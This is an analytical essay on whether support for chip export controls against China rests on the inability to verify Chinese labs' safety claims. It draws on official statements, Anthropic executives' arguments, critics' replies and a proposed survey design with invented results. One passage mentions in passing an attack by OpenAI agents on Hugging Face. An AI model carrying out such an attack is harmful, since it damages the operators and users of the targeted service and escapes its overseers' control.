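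Unchanged support for denial would be hard to interpret, because a report that a lab is careful can lower a supporter's estimate of one danger while raising their estimate of another. Suppose a supporter worries about accidents and about deliberate use by the state, with harm measured in made-up units. Accidents would do 1 unit of harm if the lab is careful and 5 if it is careless. Deliberate use would do 10 units if the lab is careful, because its models then follow instructions, and 6 if it is careless. If the supporter thinks the lab is equally likely to be careful or careless, the expected harm is 3 + 8 = 11. Once inspectors confirm that the lab is careful, the expected harm is 1 + 10, which is also 11, so the supporter wants denial exactly as much as before.

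People can also have more than one sufficient reason. A senator who thinks either the Chinese military or unsafe labs would be enough reason to vote for chip controls won't switch sides when one of those worries disappears. So the thought experiment can show whether someone's support depends on a reason, but not whether they hold that reason sincerely.

### The reasons officials gave for the chip rules

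No government has run this test, but American officials have had to explain their chip rules in public several times. The table lists the main changes to those rules, the reasons officials gave when announcing them, and what officials wanted to know about the sale.

| Date | Change | Reasons officials gave | What officials wanted to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced chips and chipmaking tools going to China | Advanced weapons, faster military decisions, human rights abuses | Where the goods were going and for what use |
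| October 2023 | Wider technical limits, and coverage of Chinese-headquartered companies abroad | Military decisions, electronic warfare, intelligence, surveillance | Who ultimately owned the buyer |
| January 2025 | Limits on chip exports to most countries, and controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, mass surveillance | Whether data centres were secure and who used them |
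| May 2025 | Withdrawal of the January 2025 rule | Burdens on American companies and damage to diplomatic relations | Does not apply |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for chips such as the H200 | American jobs, manufacturing and revenue, with national security protected | How powerful the chips were, who was buying them and whether the use was military |

None of these announcements cites a Chinese lab's testing practices, or the difficulty of checking them, as a reason. The January 2025 announcement comes closest because it describes how powerful AI might be misused, and a careful lab could make it harder for criminals to get help with weapons or hacking. But the White House also included the Chinese government among those who might misuse it.

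The export rules require verification of chips and buyers, but they do not require anyone to test the models that buyers train on those chips. The January 2026 policy called for independent testing in the United States before export, in which a laboratory confirms that the chip is no more powerful than the licence allows.

The officials behind the 2022 controls were thinking mostly about capability. Chris McGuire, who worked in the Biden administration, recalled in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates* that their theory in 2021 and 2022 was that AI would improve very quickly as developers used more computing power, so chips would matter more and more. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said three weeks before the October 2022 rule that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. That goal gives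 a government reason to deny chips to a rival's labs whether or not those labs are careful.

The case of Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, is the closest thing to a real test. In May 2024 it joined the international safety commitments that companies made in Seoul, alongside OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, a blacklist that makes American technology much harder to buy, and said its AI research was helping to modernise China's military. Zhipu disputed this. The pledge didn't verify that Zhipu was safe, so the case can't show what officials would have done about a lab they knew to be safe. But officials didn't cite doubts about the pledge, and better proof of safety wouldn't have answered the accusation that Zhipu was helping China's military.

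The Trump administration's decisions to loosen the controls, like the decisions to tighten them, followed officials' changing view of American advantage. When the administration let Nvidia resume sales of a weaker chip, the H20, in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. In December, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. No Chinese lab had become easier to inspect in the meantime.

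Official explanations are imperfect evidence of motive. American law lets the government restrict exports for reasons of national security and foreign policy, so lawyers drafting a rule will describe any worry in those terms. An official who privately feared that a careless Chinese lab would lose control of a model might have cited only "national security". But these officials specifically mentioned radar jamming and facial recognition, and they could have mentioned safety testing too.

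### How Anthropic argues for denial

If claim 5 is true of anyone, it should be true of Anthropic, which writes more than most companies about both AI safety and chip controls. Since January 2025, its leaders have given several reasons for denying China compute, most prominently the power of the Chinese state.

In his January 2025 essay on DeepSeek, quoted in the forum post *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and export controls*, Amodei described the purpose of the controls as "keeping democratic nations at the forefront of AI development". NBC DFW reported that he didn't see DeepSeek "themselves as adversaries" but thought export controls were more critical than ever. He wrote that the company's researchers seemed smart and curious, and that the problem was the authoritarian government they answered to. This nearly answers the thought experiment directly, since he was willing to think well of the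 people in the lab and still wanted to deny them chips.

Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, went further in testimony to the House of Representatives that June, arguing that AI built in authoritarian nations will be "inescapably intertwined and imbued with authoritarianism", whatever its builders' personal preferences (Clark, 2025). On this view, an inspector's report on how conscientious the builders are should carry little weight.

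Other statements focus on staying ahead. Amodei (2025) co-wrote a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed with Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, which called for strong export controls and a "historic advantage" for the United States and the free world. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee in December 2025 that the one thing to remember was that chips and chipmaking tools were the most important controllable factor that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025) divides the competition into building the best models, spreading them around the world and using them at home, a framework that leaves out how carefully Chinese labs test their models.

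Chhabra also told the senators that Anthropic had stopped serving companies majority-owned by entities based in restricted regions such as China, wherever those companies operate. This is a private version of an actor-based control, so a Chinese-owned firm in Singapore can't regain access by showing that it would use the model responsibly.

Chinese labs' safety practices are part of the third reason Anthropic gives for denying compute to China in its May 2026 paper. The first reason is repression. Anthropic argues that AI could remove a dictatorship's dependence on human enforcers. The second is military power. For example, if a Chinese lab had been first to build a model like Claude Mythos Preview, the CCP would have had first use of its ability to find and exploit software flaws. The third is that a neck-and-neck race would push companies in both countries to release models without prudent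 testing, and would make governments reluctant to regulate. Anthropic includes figures on Chinese labs' disclosures and refusal rates in this third argument.

Confirming a lab's safety claims would weaken the third reason but not remove it. Two careful, equally advanced labs would still feel pressure to release first, though perhaps less if each knew the other wasn't cutting corners on safety. Confirmation would not weaken the first two reasons, and it might strengthen the military one.

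When Anthropic's leaders do criticise a Chinese lab's safety, they mostly rely on what they think they know. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, Amodei said that DeepSeek's model had done worse than any other Anthropic had tested at withholding information about biological weapons. The 94 percent jailbreak figure in the May 2026 paper is also a test result. Only the count of labs that had published safety evaluations concerns what outsiders can't see. So even the safety part of Anthropic's case rests more on observed practice than on missing confirmation, the opposite of what claim 5 predicts.

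Amodei came closest to the thought experiment in his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he considered a Chinese lab that is safe in practice and concluded that the main danger would remain. He argued that American companies could slow down only as far as their lead over China allowed, and that otherwise projects associated with the CCP would pull ahead. He expected those projects to run alignment risks that American companies were avoiding, but wrote that "even if they avoid those risks", they would be in a position to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes the passage to attack it.

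Shultz objects that Amodei implies, without evidence, that people in China don't care about alignment. Shultz also argues that American companies aren't preventing misalignment as carefully as Amodei suggests. Both points have some force. In a paper four months earlier, Anthropic had acknowledged growing concern among Chinese researchers, and Amodei wrote the essay partly in response to the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face. But both objections address the part of his argument about accidents. If Shultz is right, Amodei's case for denial rests even more heavily on military power.

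In the last of the essay's three steps, Amodei asks democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones while "taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance". He wants to verify whether China would keep an agreement to slow down. This is different from verifying a lab's safety claims, because a Chinese lab could test its models impeccably and still break such an agreement.

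This gives claim 5 a more defensible form. Someone may support denial because they want to limit China's power, and prefer it to a treaty because they don't think anyone could verify China's compliance. Better verification might then reduce support for denial by making a treaty look workable, even if nobody's opinion of Chinese labs changed.

Amodei's case isn't only about China's power, either. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he listed chip controls, transparency laws and data on jobs as measures that "many safety advocates (including Anthropic)" had supported while the risks were still unclear. He described such measures as ways to keep options open, prepare for a fast response or see what was coming. Keeping options open is a kind of safety reason, but it applies to any country that might build dangerous AI, so by itself it doesn't explain why China in particular should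 be denied chips.

### Whether the safety reasons are cover for commercial ones

Chinese critics offer a simpler explanation, commercial self-interest. In *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a *Global Times* report republished by People's Daily, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said that Amodei wants to restrict Chinese companies to protect his own company's competitive advantage. In the *Global Times* report *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026), the Beijing analyst Zhang Xiaorong said that leading companies were turning a temporary technical lead into lasting barriers for everyone else.

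Amodei had been asking for strong chip controls since at least January 2025, some 20 months before his September essay. According to the Global Times, the essay came out the day after reports that Anthropic was preparing to raise $100 billion in a share sale. The timing looks bad for Anthropic, but since he already held the position, the sale can at most explain why he repeated it that week.

The policies Anthropic supports don't reveal its motives, because a company worried about both Chinese power and unsafe AI would favour the same ones as a company that wanted to hobble its competitors. Nvidia's motives are no clearer. It has argued against the controls, which cost it sales, but it may also believe its arguments.

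American critics make the same accusation. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, told the companies to "stop pretending" that their motive for a slowdown was purely altruistic. The word "purely" makes this easy to accept, since hardly any company has pure motives. It would be more useful to know whether commercial interest alone would lead Anthropic to this position, but nobody outside the company is well placed to judge.

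Xiang Ligang, another analyst in the People's Daily report, pointed out that some American officials share Amodei's view of China. Most of them have no AI company to protect, so whatever Anthropic's motives, commercial interest in selling AI models is unlikely to be the main reason controls have had support from both parties in Congress and under successive presidents.

### Opaque labs at home and in allied countries

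People who would deny compute to any lab they can't check should want to deny it to some American labs, such as Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever founded in 2024. It set out to build AI far beyond human ability, planned to release nothing until it succeeded, and published almost nothing about its work. No prominent supporter of controls on China seems to have objected when Google agreed in April 2025 to supply the company with AI chips through its cloud service. SpaceX's AI lab stayed out of METR's pilot in early 2026, yet Anthropic buys computing power from SpaceX, for about $1.25 billion a month according to the Global Times.

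Anthropic also wants checks on American labs. In June 2026, Amodei proposed compulsory testing under which the government could block models that posed unacceptable risks. Anthropic's position therefore combines activity-based control of American labs with actor-based control of Chinese labs.

Someone who cares only about verifying safety claims might support inspecting American labs but denying compute to Chinese ones, even though this looks like a double standard. Congress can order an American lab to admit testers, but it can't order a lab in Beijing to do so.

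Allied countries offer a better test of whether unverifiable safety claims drive this support, because American inspectors have no right to enter a lab in Paris either. The January 2025 rule let France and 17 other close allies and partners buy American chips with few limits, but set tighter limits for Poland, Portugal, Switzerland, Israel and India. Officials based these limits on how close a country was to the United States and how likely its chips were to be diverted. They didn't compare the safety reports of Mistral, the leading French lab, with those of labs in the countries with tighter limits.

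The Gulf states are American partners but not democracies, which makes them a harder case. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to each receive the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. Those conditions were mainly meant to stop the chips or the technology from reaching China. If officials had been worried about opaque labs or authoritarian governments in general, they would probably have hesitated longer.

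When neither an ally's lab nor a rival's has confirmed safety claims, the alliance explains why officials treat the two labs differently. Defenders of this difference can say that officials start with a better opinion of the ally's lab and so rate it as less risky, which may be reasonable.

A few people come close to passing the test. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, describes the view of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. It would try to slow China only if the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race. Its support for restricting China therefore depends on what China does, and it would accept restrictions on American labs first.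 By contrast, the November essay to which Lifland was responding says that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes an arrangement in which member states would regulate their own frontier labs and share the benefits of safe AI with other countries. They would use export controls, among other tools, to stop states outside the arrangement from undercutting it. Denying compute would then partly be a penalty for staying outside the rules. But the United States and its democratic allies would lead the arrangement, so a Chinese official might doubt whether China would really be allowed to join.

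### Whether chip controls count as AI safety

Among researchers, the argument about motives has become an argument about whether to call export controls "AI safety". Zilan Qian's essay "Why We Shouldn't Call Export Controls 'AI Safety'" argues that Americans who do so damage the cause of AI safety in China. As summarised in the reply, *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, she describes American researchers who share their work on export controls with Chinese people and assume that they will support it. She explains this with the saying "your butt decides your head", meaning that where people sit determines what they think.

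The reply accepts her account of the symptoms but disputes the cause. According to the reply, these researchers reason that AI safety is in everyone's interest and that fewer powerful AI systems means less risk, so everyone should support controls. The reply argues that they have skipped the question of who gets to keep the chips. People may agree that only a few should hold such power and still disagree completely about who they should be.

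Each additional frontier lab can add to the risk of catastrophe, which is a safety argument for denying compute whether or not anyone can check a lab. Suppose every frontier lab is confirmed to be careful and has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, independently of the others. With five labs, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9 percent. A sixth lab raises it to 5.9 percent, and denying that lab compute would prevent the increase.

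But the calculation gives the same result if the sixth lab is in California. The argument supports having fewer labs, so a supporter needs another reason to start with the Chinese ones. *Export Controls Are AI Safety* shows where that reason comes from by listing three groups of supporters: AI researchers worried about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad), people who see China as an enemy or an unethical state, and protectionists. Its author falls somewhere between these groups, hoping that controls will reduce existential risk and also hinder surveillance and repression.

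Part of the disagreement is over what "AI safety" means. The reply argues that the term should cover harm that users do on purpose, including human rights abuses by a government. On that definition, keeping chips from a repressive state is almost automatically a safety measure. If the term covers only accidents, the controls need a separate justification. A Chinese researcher who understands "safety" in the narrow sense could fairly feel misled on learning that the policy is aimed at the Chinese government.

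The author also holds views that are hard to reconcile with claim 5. They find it "ridiculous" to think China will adopt no safety measures without Western help, and they aren't convinced that anyone needs to limit Chinese frontier models yet, because current models seem well below the threshold for danger. They would stop chip sales but give Chinese companies broad access to cloud computing, with some monitoring for dangerous uses. The author thus supports controls as a safety measure despite having some confidence in Chinese labs, and mainly wants to decide who holds the hardware.

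The author is probably right to divide supporters into three groups, but the division is one person's impression and doesn't include an estimate of each group's size. If only a small minority of supporters are worried about existential risk, claim 5 could be true of many in that minority and still explain very little of the support for controls in Washington.

### What surveys could settle

Surveys could measure how confirming a lab's safety claims affects support for chip controls, but no published poll or survey experiment appears to isolate that effect. Researchers would have to vary what people know about a lab's safety while keeping everything else the same.

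Existing polls measure related attitudes. In a 2025 Gallup survey, about four in five Americans said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. This suggests the public cares about more than winning a race with China. The survey doesn't show how many of those people would support selling chips to a Chinese lab that followed such rules.

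Surveys that measure trust, perceived risk and support for regulation together can't show whether concern about verification drives support for denying compute to China. Someone who dislikes the Chinese government may, for that reason alone, distrust Chinese labs, rate them as dangerous and favour chip controls. The three answers would go together even if the person had never thought about verification. Comparisons of how much people in different countries trust the United States or China have a further problem, because they measure opinions about governments rather than about how labs test their models.

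Research on war offers a better model. In *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (2013), Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks asked people in the United States and Britain whether they would support a military strike on a country that was building nuclear weapons. They randomly varied whether the country was described as a democracy and whether it was described as an ally. Calling it a democracy cut support for a strike by more than ten percentage points in both countries, mainly because people found a democracy less threatening and felt worse about attacking it. The experiment shows that a country's identity can change opinion a good deal even when its weapons programme stays the same, though people may well react less strongly to a chip sale than to an air strike.

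A similar experiment could test claim 5. Respondents would read about a company that wants to buy 50,000 advanced American chips and whose models are about as capable as the best American ones. Some would read that the company is Chinese and others that it is French. Each would also read either that outsiders can't confirm the company's safety claims, that an inspection confirmed them, or that an inspection found the company careless. Respondents would then say whether the government should block the sale.

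The table gives invented results for the four most informative versions, as the percentage who would block the sale.

| If this is what drives opinion | Chinese, unconfirmed | Chinese, confirmed careful | French, unconfirmed | French, confirmed careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of confirmation, wherever the lab is | 70 | 35 | 65 | 30 |
| Rivalry with China | 70 | 66 | 20 | 16 |
| Lack of confirmation, but only from a rival | 70 | 35 | 20 | 16 |

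The pattern in the last row would best support the argument as people usually make it. In that pattern, confirmation matters a great deal, but respondents demand it only of the Chinese company.

The versions in which inspectors find carelessness would help separate reactions to missing confirmation from reactions to suspected bad practice. If people are as willing to block the unconfirmed company as the careless one, they are treating a lack of evidence as proof of carelessness. Researchers could also add a version in which inspectors visited ten similar companies and found five of them careful. If respondents think the unvisited company is as likely to be careless as one of those ten, but would block the unvisited company more often, they would be reacting to the missing confirmation itself.

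Letting inspectors in may also make China seem friendlier, whatever they find. One more version could test for this by describing an inspection that China welcomed but that reached no conclusion. If support for blocking the sale falls as much there as it does after a good report, people are responding to the invitation, not to the lab's safety. The researchers should also ask each respondent to rate separately the likelihood of an accident, military use, repression and harm to American companies, since a fall in one worry could hide a rise in another.

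The experiment would need about 400 respondents per version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a ten-point difference between two versions at the usual 5 percent significance level. The third pattern concerns how much more confirmation matters for the Chinese company than for the French one. Because this compares two differences, detecting a ten-point gap would take about 800 respondents per version, or some 4,700 for the six basic versions.

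Even a clear result would describe only the views of the public, which doesn't write chip rules. A smaller survey of congressional staff and export-control officials would be more relevant, although people whose job is to defend a policy may give its official reasons. It might reveal more to ask them what an inspection would have to show for them to support a sale than to ask why they oppose one now.

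Researchers would also have to check whether respondents believed the inspectors. Anyone who assumes that Beijing staged the visit would still consider the lab's safety claims unconfirmed, even if the version they read said inspectors had confirmed them.
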